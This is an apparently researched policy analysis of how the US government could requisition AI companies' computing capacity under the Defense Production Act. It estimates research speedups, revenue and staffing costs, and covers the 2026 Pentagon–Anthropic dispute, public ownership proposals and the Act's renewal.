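Economists usually find lower elasticities between labour and capital in other industries, such as 0.7 in one estimate for American manufacturing. Forethought objects that such studies typically cover only about twofold changes in the labour-to-capital ratio, whereas a runaway acceleration of AI research would involve changes of a thousandfold or more. This objection is much weaker for a requisition, because a 4.5-fold change is not far outside what economists have observed.

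The table applies each estimate to the same jump, holding research labour constant. Compute and labour have equal weights in every row except the last.

| Assumption | Speed with 4.5 times the chips | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0, frontier experiments (Whitfill and Wu) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Elasticity 0.7, as in manufacturing | 1.9 | 5 |
| Elasticity 0.83, lower end of Forethought's range | 2.0 | 32 |
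| Elasticity 1, the square-root model | 2.1 | None |
| Elasticity 2.58, raw compute (Whitfill and Wu) | 2.5 | None |
| Compute raised to the power 2/3 | 2.7 | None |

The last row uses a figure from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), as reported in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. They call for trials that randomly assign compute budgets to research teams, which would measure the effect far better than old spending figures can.

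The choice of model makes little difference for an increase of this size, though it would matter a great deal for a thousandfold one. Unless extra chips are nearly useless without extra staff, research speeds up by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. All the rows assume that compute and labour were in balance beforehand, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the world's stock of AI chips and 2 to 3 times a year in the staff of leading AI companies. The gain would be smaller if researchers already have more chips than they can use well, and larger if they spend much of their time waiting for access to chips.

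### Why the extra speed would fade

A one-time increase in chips would add lasting knowledge but speed up research only temporarily, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume that companies' research effort tripled each year, and use an earlier estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. On these figures, effort had to keep growing just to hold progress steady. Raising effort once to 2.1 times its old level would therefore equal about eight months of normal growth in effort, and raising it to 1.6 times would equal about five. The project would end up roughly that far ahead in algorithms, and its pace would then drift back towards normal.

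AI could change this by doing more of the research itself. A better model finds improvements faster, and those improvements produce a still better model. If this feedback is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people, and an early jump would be worth far more than eight months.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%, but they think the true figure has been lower. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold claim very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% a point by the same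 arithmetic. These figures are averages over more than a year, however, and the newest models probably add more per point than the older ones did.

Tadepalli's results are more favourable to acceleration. In his model, acceleration sustains itself if each doubling of past research effort more than doubles both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks. He estimates 3.45 doublings for the first and 1.07 for the second, but both ranges are wide and include values too low to sustain acceleration. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, progress accelerated in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading that as a probability.

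Earlier estimates of the return on software research also fall both above and below one. Tadepalli lists 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) from Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study using computer vision, and 1.89 from Ho and Whitfill for language models. But according to the forum summary, Ho and Whitfill also found that accounting for the need for compute cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below one.

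Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips used for experiments and training, which is a serious omission for a requisition because those uses compete with agents for the same machines. The model still helps show what seized chips would contribute. In 80% of his cases, the weaker condition is the amount of research each chip delivers, and taking more chips has the same immediate effect as making each chip deliver more. At his baseline rate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year, so running agents on 4.5 times as many chips would equal about 20 months of efficiency gains.

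It would still be a one-time gain. In both his model and that of Cunningham and colleagues, whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how strongly AI improvements feed back into research, not directly on the number of chips. A requisition could bring self-sustaining acceleration closer if it led to models that contribute much more to research, but it could not by itself keep research accelerating when that feedback is weak.

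### What lost revenue would cost

A company that stops serving customers loses income and some of its investors' confidence, and it needs both to buy its next chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. It argues that investors prefer to expand in stages, checking what each generation of products earns before they pay for a larger one. A requisition would take those products off the market, so investors could no longer use their earnings to decide whether to fund the next stage.

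Suppose, for illustration, that the largest company's fleet would have grown by a factor of 2.25 a year, and that the national project's fleet grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year because customers and investors have gone. The project starts with 4.5 times as much computing power as the company.

| Years after requisition | Project | Company without requisition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
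| 2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The company would have caught up after about 2.7 years, which is the logarithm of 4.5 divided by the logarithm of 2.25/1.3. The project would stay ahead in total computing done since the requisition until about 4.1 years, so a government that cared only about the next two years would still gain from the requisition.

The gain from a smaller increase in research compute would run out sooner. If one company doubled its research compute by moving its own serving fleet to research, the same loss of growth would use up the gain in 15 months. Faster normal growth in compute would also shorten the lead. OpenAI reports that its computing power, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2025. Against a company whose compute tripled every year, the project's 4.5-fold lead would last about 22 months.

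The drop from 2.25 to 1.3 is the weakest part of the illustration, because nobody knows how investors would react. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending mostly with outside investment and only partly with revenue. Investors might keep funding the companies if they expected the government to return a much more valuable company, or leave at once if they feared it would never return the company. The government could also buy new chips with public money. If that kept the fleet growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, the project would never lose its lead, but taxpayers would have to replace what customers and investors had been paying.

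Requisition would slow growth less at first, because much of what the companies had already ordered would keep arriving. Epoch AI estimates that a large purchase of chips takes about half a year, and data centres take longer. If growth stayed normal for the first year and then slowed, the break-even point would move to 3.7 years. Growth would also take a year or two to recover after the government returned the fleet, because the companies would have to start ordering again.

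Epoch AI also expected the companies' growth to slow anyway, because each tenfold increase in scale would add roughly a year to building times. If their growth was going to fall to 1.8 times a year, the gain would last about 4.6 years. OpenAI's growth in 2025 is evidence against an early slowdown, but a single year doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

### Moving the people, the code and the chips

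These calculations assume the project starts at full speed, which it would not. Officials would have to decide which machines to take and move customers' data off them. Engineers would then need to connect separate fleets, install research software and test everything together. Chips that run agents need the least conversion, so it would probably make sense to start with those.

Halting research would set the project back because the company would otherwise have kept improving its models. If research stopped for three months and then ran 2.1 times as fast as before, the project would need nearly three more months to reach the point the company would have reached without the requisition. At 1.6 times as fast, it would need almost five. If the disruption lasted six months and research then ran 1.6 times as fast, more than fifteen months would pass in total before the project got ahead.

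Staff could be a bigger problem than machines. A classified project would need people with security clearances, which commonly take months, and many foreign researchers might not qualify. Others would refuse to work for the government, or leave for a company or country that would let them publish. With 4.5 times the chips and an elasticity of 0.5, losing 30% of research labour would reduce the speedup from 1.6 times to 1.2 times, and losing 44% would eliminate it. In the square-root model, if labour has the same weight as compute, the project could lose 78% of its labour before it did worse than the original company.

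The number of researchers lost may understate the damage, because the best researchers have the most alternatives. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a project that kept most of its staff but lost its leading scientists could easily end up slower.

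Pooling companies would also bring in researchers from the other companies, which could more than make up for departures. But those researchers have spent years using their own company's code, training software, data and ways of measuring whether a change has worked, and a technique that helps one company's model may do nothing for another's. The simplest solution is to make everyone use one company's system, but the other teams would get much less done in the first months while they learned it. Managers would have to rank people who had recently been competitors and cancel work that some of them cared about, probably while officials were asking for weekly results.

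The project would also have to wait for smaller trial runs, which Berg and Ho warn must come before a very large one. If it needed five month-long trials, and each depended on the result of the one before, it would wait five months. Extra chips could let it try several versions at each stage and perhaps avoid a sixth trial.

However, merging the companies' research would have the advantage of ending secrecy between them. Suppose four companies each make ten useful improvements in a year, and six of the ten are the same everywhere. Each company knows ten improvements, but together they have found twenty-two. A merged project would start with all twenty-two, and this initial gain would take almost no computing power. The project could also reassign the three teams that would have rediscovered the common six, which would speed up its research every year after that.

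The value of sharing methods depends on how much the companies keep from each other, and there is little public information about that. Researchers change jobs often, so many ideas have probably spread already. Some improvements would also fail in the project's chosen code, and teams inside one large organisation duplicate each other's work too. Sharing methods still looks like the most dependable benefit of a merger. The government could get part of that benefit without taking any chips, by persuading the companies to exchange results under an antitrust exemption like the one the shipping lines use.

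Data may be harder to pool. According to the Epoch AI essay on software progress, better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Companies could share their training data quickly, unless contracts or privacy rules prevented it. But a project that stopped serving the public would no longer see how people use its models and where the models fail. It could use some of the seized chips to run agents that write and check new training problems, but this works best for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

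### When military use slows research

If the Pentagon took its 30,000 chips from the 100,000 that a company used for research, the company's research would slow by 16% under the square-root model. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would slow by 18%. If adapting models for the army also took a tenth of the company's research labour, the 18% would rise to 21%.

An order for serving chips would take no research chips, so it wouldn't reduce research compute at first. If the government paid the full contract price, the order might do little harm later either, but it could slow research if the payment didn't make up for the customers the company lost. Suppose that as a result the company's fleet grows by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 2.25, as in the earlier illustration, and research keeps the same share of the chips. After two years the company has a third of the research compute it would otherwise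 have had. With the same staff, its research runs at 50 to 58% of the speed it would have reached.

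## Threats, ownership proposals and the Act's renewal in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, apparently the first time the government had threatened an AI company with the Act's compulsory powers. The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's model Claude, and the Pentagon did not ask for more computing power. The episode still matters for requisition because lawyers had to work out publicly how Title I applies to a running AI service, and because the government soon found another way to pressure the company.

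### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July. Talks broke down in September over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

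In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memorandum telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Hegseth warned that the government could otherwise use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion.

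Amodei said he accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also thought current AI systems were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse a task during a campaign, although Anthropic said its limits had not affected any mission.

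On Friday 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the government did not follow through on its threat to use the Act. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that it was inconsistent to treat Claude as indispensable early in the week and as too dangerous to keep by Friday. The government also planned to keep using the model for another six months. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

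### What the Pentagon could have ordered

The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein published an analysis of what the government could lawfully demand. The easiest demand to defend is priority access, in which the government gets the same product as everyone else, but first. He considers that power well established, and it was not in dispute. If the Pentagon had wanted 30,000 chips' worth of Claude's ordinary output, Anthropic could have disputed little beyond the delivery date.

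It is much less clear whether the government could have demanded Claude without the two contractual limits. The government's best argument is that a contract term is not part of the product, because removing it would change the conditions of sale but not the model's parameters or abilities. The Commerce Department could override Anthropic's usual right to insist on its regular terms, or the government could cite the allocation power, whose text lets the president set conditions.

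Anthropic's best argument is that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no one a version of Claude without them. On that view, the Pentagon would be demanding a new product, and Baker had pointed out in 2021 that the Act does not clearly authorise this. Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the Act applies to AI, thought that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

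Anthropic's history somewhat weakens its argument. It had already written a separate policy for government customers and offered to drop most of the remaining limits, so it could evidently change its terms without making a different product. Anthropic could reply that it had never sold Claude to anyone without the last two limits. A judge might accept that, but would then have to explain why those two limits define the product when the others did not.

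Rozenshtein thinks the government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model no longer refused. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model does under a different contract. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple, since the Act expressly grants powers of compulsion and the old procedural statute in the Apple case did not. Anthropic would also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how to train a model. The Supreme Court has recognised some algorithmic choices as protected expression, but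 several justices doubt how far that protection extends.

Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would obey a government order under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. But the government might never need to issue its order. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

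An order for chips would avoid much of this argument, because a government that already has a model could run it on 30,000 requisitioned chips under its own rules. It would need Anthropic's agreement, or a much more aggressive order, only if it wanted Claude specifically, as the Pentagon did at least until that Friday.

### Exclusion and the court rulings

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers defence contracts and gives the company no notice. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can apply beyond defence contracts and normally gives the company 30 days to respond, though officials can skip this in urgent cases. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either statute, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

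Hegseth's announcement went well beyond ending a contract, saying that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power, are also large Pentagon contractors. If Hegseth had enforced his statement literally, Anthropic could have lost access to nearly all its chips. The government would not have gained any, since Amazon and Google would have kept the chips to rent to other customers. Endrias and Rozenshtein saw no legal basis for such a boycott and compared the government's approach to the start of a "partial nationalization" of the AI industry.

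The formal decision, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was narrower. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere, and could presumably still rent chips to Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute has its own route for review. At first, a federal court in California barred the government from enforcing the wider ban, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion during the case. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the appeals judges saw Anthropic's risk as mainly financial and gave more weight to the Pentagon's control of its purchases during a war. A court might refuse to suspend a requisition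 for the same reason, since courts usually assume that a financial loss can be compensated later.

The California court set aside the designation under section 3252 on 27 August. That section concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that a company openly enforcing its contract was not an adversary. According to press reports, the judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

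On 25 September the Washington court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 statute by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They also rejected its free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not the company's public statements.

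Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor who enforces a lawful restriction that officials dislike. In National Law Review's example, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, as every cloud provider can, might count as a risk because it could deny the government access.

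A company might be able to use the majority's reasoning in a future dispute over the Act. If training a model to refuse a task changes the product's design, a Claude that does not refuse is arguably a different product. That would support Anthropic's position on retraining and perhaps some of its argument about contract terms. But the ruling also gives the government an alternative to the Act that requires no compensation. Officials can tell a company to accept their terms or lose its defence business. This threat works only if the company wants the business, and it produces no computing power, so it would be a poor tool for a government that urgently needed chips.

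On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing before the panel or the full appeals court, arguing that the majority had turned a statute aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges had ignored evidence of retaliation. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the ruling's breadth make a rehearing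 plausible.

### Power stations, munitions and fuel

While the Anthropic dispute was going through the courts, the administration used the Act for other things, mostly by offering money.

On 20 April Trump signed five determinations under section 303, the part of Title III that covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. They covered coal and baseload power stations, the electricity grid and its equipment, natural gas, petroleum, and large energy projects. The first three matter most for data centres, which need a grid connection and then a steady supply of power. Subsidies for transformers or gas pipelines would not help a government that needed chips within weeks, but they make it quicker to build new computing capacity, which over several years weakens the case for requisitioning existing capacity.

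Each determination used the emergency waiver to skip some of the Act's usual requirements for such purchases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion for the Act, while Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for it since 2020. The largest items the Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

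On 11 June Trump used the Act for munitions, which the war with Iran had depleted. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he relied on the section on voluntary agreements, which also underlies the sealift agreement. By the time Trump signed the memorandum, Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, had spent about nine months working on an agreement that would bring companies from across the defence industry together to discuss shortages. Officials who want a similar agreement on chips would therefore be wise to start well before they need it.

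Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's note of 26 October, describes a determination that lets the secretary of war buy petroleum products and support refining and transport projects. The determination has the same title as one of those issued in April and may be the same measure. It gives the government no claim on computing power, though many data centres keep diesel generators for emergencies.

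These measures fit a criticism that free-market writers have made for years. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act as a general tool to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. The coal and petroleum subsidies give his argument some support, although an army does need fuel and electricity. None of these measures required anyone to give up property or customers, so an order to displace customers from a serving fleet would be a much bigger step than anything the administration did under the Act in 2026.

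### Shares in AI companies

Politicians and critics also proposed some public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a compulsory public stake. The White House held talks about companies donating equity. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, wanted the government to nationalize failing AI laboratories. These ideas mainly concern who profits from AI and who answers for it, and they would give the state less control over computing power than one might expect.

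A rated order is more useful than 49% of the shares to a government that wants 30,000 chips next week, because a shareholder can vote for a company's directors but cannot reassign its machines. A public stake of less than half would not normally let the government choose the board. With a majority, it could appoint directors who favoured defence work, but they would still have to honour the company's contracts with customers and consider the other shareholders. Section 707 of the Act would not protect a company that broke a contract only to please its largest shareholder.

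What the public would own also depends on which company the stake is in. Because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, a stake in either would give the public a share of its models and leases. A stake in Amazon or Microsoft would give it a more direct share of the chips, but also of unrelated assets such as warehouses and office software.

Sanders's proposed stake would not depend on the companies' consent. If Congress took the shares, the owners would demand just compensation. A tax payable in shares might avoid that, though the companies would certainly challenge it. Buying a 15% stake in Anthropic would cost about $135 billion, based on the reported valuation of more than $900 billion that the Washington court mentioned in its September ruling. For that money the government could buy more than sixteen fleets of 100,000 chips at $8 billion each, if that many chips were for sale.

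Donated equity would avoid the problem of compensation, but a company donating shares could choose which kind to give, and would probably prefer those with few or no votes. The government accepted similarly limited influence over the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the company, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Donations might also make requisition less likely, because stopping an AI company from serving its customers would reduce the value of the government's shares.

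The government has already used the Act to take a stake in one company. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earths, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, enough to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303 of the Act, which does not expressly mention buying shares. Some members of Congress have asked what the legal basis for the purchase was.

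Schneier's proposal goes furthest, since the state would own the whole laboratory. But a laboratory that has run out of money has probably also fallen behind on its cloud bills. Bankruptcy law would give it some time to keep its leases if the rent were paid, and the government, as the new owner, would have to pay it. The state would then have the models and whichever researchers stayed, but would be renting the same chips at the same price. Such a failure is also most likely when demand for AI has fallen, and a government that only wanted computing power could then rent it cheaply without buying a laboratory. Nationalization would make more sense as a way to keep dangerous models from a careless buyer.

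David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had already ruled out a federal bailout for AI in November 2025. He wrote that the country had at least five companies building leading models and that others would replace any that failed. He is probably right about computing power, because a cloud company whose tenant goes bankrupt still has its chips and will look for another tenant. His argument is weaker if several companies fail together, or if the one that fails has something the others lack.

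Free-market critics also worry that a government that owned shares in companies would be regulating them, buying from them and profiting from them at the same time, and might favour them over others. This is a serious objection to all three proposals, but it applies less to a rated order, which ends when the company has delivered.

The government has so far settled for much less. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. They did not promise any computing power, and the accord is voluntary, so a court could not enforce it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a large share of the chips, did not sign. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super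 Intelligence Force". Clayton might one day ask companies for capacity, but the appointment alone gave him no power to take it.

### The bill to renew the Act

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend it for five years, to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 on 15 April, although each party has accused the other of abusing the Act. By 13 August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

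The bill's most important change for AI companies is that the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The Service thinks this could restrict how presidents use the power.

A president could meet the condition quickly. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and Trump declared one over energy on his first day back in office. He could declare one over Chinese AI just as easily, and Congress would need enough votes to override a veto to end it. But he would have to declare it publicly and then argue that the order addressed that emergency, which would make it harder to assemble chips for a secret national AI project. A cloud company that received an order would also have another ground for challenging it in court.

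The condition could also cause trouble for routine orders, because each of the Pentagon's rated orders, even for ordinary equipment, would apparently need a declared emergency. Officials would probably find one that fitted, since presidents have renewed the emergency of September 2001 every year for more than two decades. If officials stretched old emergencies to cover routine purchases, the new limit would soon restrict very little.

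Several smaller changes would make it easier to organise a requisition of computing time:

- The director of the White House budget office would become executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee and coordinate the use of Title I. No president has ever appointed an executive director, although Congress originally provided for one in 2009.
- Agencies would have to write a yearly strategy for using the Act, including the results of a practice exercise.
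- A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, such as AI and semiconductors, affect national defence.
- Private experts could volunteer for a reserve that trains them for temporary government work in an emergency.
- The maximum fine for refusing to give information under the Act would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

The reserve of experts may be the most useful of these, although its members might have to ration their own employers' chips.

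The bill would also let the government buy more without compelling anyone. The Title III fund could carry over $2 billion from one year to the next, up from $750 million. The new limit is about a quarter of the price of the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips. The government would have to notify Congress of purchases above $100 million but would no longer need its approval. However, the bill would abolish the emergency waiver that Trump used in April, so the president could not skip the remaining steps to save time.

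It would also limit public ownership. The government could not use the Act to buy shares if it would end up with 15% or more of a company. It could buy smaller stakes only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and would have to sell them as soon as commercially feasible. Leading AI companies have had little difficulty raising money, so few would qualify. Sanders and Schneier would need separate laws for their proposals, and donated shares might escape the limits if the White House did not rely on the Act to accept them.

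### The Act after 30 September

Title I was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress did not pass H.R. 7688 in time, but it passed a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500). The Senate approved it in August by 90 votes to 6 and the House on 1 September by 370 to 48, according to Anews' *Trump signs spending bill to prevent US government shutdown* (2026). Trump signed it on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), though some reports give the date as 3 September.

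The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the expiring authorities that the continuing resolution extended. This almost certainly refers to the Defense Production Act. The resolution's general deadline is 11 December. Title I therefore appears not to have lapsed, so a rated order for computing time placed in October or November 2026 would have had the same legal basis as one placed that summer.

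The House has since passed a version of the yearly defence bill that would renew the Act for longer, through 2031. The vote was 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate still has to agree. A simple extension would leave the president's discretion under Title I unchanged, while one that included the text of H.R. 7688 would add the emergency condition.

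Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms*, published on 29 October 2026, predicted that Congress would return after the November elections with the defence bill and the government's funding both unfinished. It said Congress might pass a large package, or another short extension into January or March 2027, and that a partial government shutdown was possible. Congress rarely lets the Act lapse for long. In the past forty years the Act has lapsed at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

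If the Act lapsed again on 11 December, four sections would remain in force. Section 104 prevents the president from using the Act to impose wage or price controls without Congress's approval. Section 707 covers broken contracts, section 708 voluntary agreements, and section 721 government reviews of foreign investment. The government could not place new rated orders under Title I, allocate computing time or demand an inventory of chips under section 705. It could still negotiate a voluntary agreement with the AI companies, but to compel anyone it would have to rely on section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which is poorly suited to inference.

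## How an order on a serving fleet would run today

Suppose the Pentagon wants one million H100-equivalents from one cloud provider for a year, to run a military AI research programme. That is about 400,000 Blackwell chips, four times the fleet in the earlier examples. They would draw nearly 1.2 gigawatts. Suppose also that the provider rents out two million H100-equivalents, 200,000 of them at sites abroad. The order would take 56% of the capacity the provider rents out in the United States.

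The Pentagon could hardly justify an order of this size just to run models. By the earlier estimate, a war ten times as demanding as the operation against Iran would need about 23,000 Blackwell chips, or one-seventeenth of the order.

### As a rated order

A Pentagon contracting officer could sign the order, because the Commerce Department lets the Defense Department put ratings on orders for approved programmes. CustomsMobile's *Commerce and Foreign Trade*, a copy of the regulation as it stood in May 2025, lists A7 as the symbol for defence electronic and communications equipment, which is probably the closest category. The order would then carry the rating DO-A7, or DX-A7 if the defence secretary or his deputy had approved the higher priority. If no approved programme fitted, a cabinet member would first have to determine in writing that a new one was necessary or appropriate for national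 defence. Executive Order 13603 assigns this decision to the defence secretary for military programmes and mainly to the homeland security secretary for civilian ones.

The Pentagon probably would not have to find that chips are scarce. The statute ties that finding to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition for any use of Title I. If the American stock of chips reaches 22 to 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, as recent growth implies, this order would take less than 5% of it.

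Under section 2004 of the September stopgap law, the Act expires on 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). A provider that received an order shortly before then could wait for the Act to lapse and argue that it no longer had to accept. If the order arrived on Monday 30 November, for example, the provider would have until 14 December to answer a DX order or until 21 December to answer a DO order. The government would be safer if the provider had already accepted, because existing contracts remain in force after the Act expires, though it is less clear whether they keep their priority. The provider's lawyers would also check the latest deadlines, since eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* shows changes to the regulation in July 2026.

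The provider could not refuse the order on the grounds that its machines were full, and the exception for a supplier's own use would not help a company that rents out two million H100-equivalents. It would have a stronger case for arguing that the order was too large, because a buyer may not use a rated order to get more than it needs. The Pentagon would have to explain why the research needed a million H100-equivalents and not 200,000.

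The provider's best reason to refuse the order might be that the Pentagon may not have a large enough appropriation to meet the provider's regular payment terms. The Commerce Department can require the provider to accept the order anyway, but it cannot supply the money.

If the provider accepted, it would choose which customers to displace, since the regulation does not rank unrated customers. It would have to change its schedule only as much as needed to meet the required delivery dates. Displaced customers could not sue it for damages, though those who had paid in advance could probably get their money back, because a refund is not damages. They would also have little claim against the government, as in the Omnia steel case.

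Rozenshtein considers priority access well established, so a court would probably let the order stand, though perhaps for fewer chips. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so the provider would have to show that officials had exceeded their powers. Hundreds of thousands of orders a year follow the same procedure, but none has been this large. At the prices below, the order would cost more than 40 times as much as General Motors' ventilator contract.

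### As an allocation of facilities

An allocation would need more preparation than a rated order but would give the provider less time to react. The Commerce Department would have to show that rated orders would not be enough and include in its written plan the determination that the programme serves national defence. If the allocation controlled the general distribution of chips, the commerce secretary would also have to make the scarcity finding and get the president's approval.

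A Commerce Department official would sign the order, rather than the Pentagon's contracting officer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the provider would have no set period to accept or reject the order and no list of grounds for refusing it. If the provider could not comply fully, it would have to notify the department immediately, explain why, and comply as far as it could in the meantime. It would also have to keep the prices and terms it had offered before the order.

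A court would probably block an order aimed at one provider, because an allocation must spread the burden fairly. The government could avoid this by spreading the order across the industry, so that each supplier gave up less than 5% of its chips, but it would then have pieces of many fleets instead of one large block. Those pieces would suit AI agents better than a large training run.

The department could direct the provider to set aside a million H100-equivalents before the Pentagon had placed an order for them. If each rents for two dollars an hour, the provider would lose about $48 million a day while they sat idle. The regulation is unclear about who would pay for this loss, and the provider could argue that the government had taken its property. Earlier allocations covered metals and medical supplies, so there is no precedent for reserving computing time.

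Customers would be in much the same position as under a rated order, except possibly those that lease a particular cluster rather than buy answers from a chatbot. If the department ordered the provider to transfer such a lease to the Pentagon, the customer could argue that the government had taken the lease, and not merely made it impossible to perform.

### As a seizure without a new law

A seizure would need only the president's signature, because no statute that clearly covers the fleet sets conditions for taking it. The president would probably declare an emergency, cite his powers as commander in chief, and tell a cabinet member to take possession. The provider would have no time to answer and no administrative grounds to refuse. It would go to federal court the same day.

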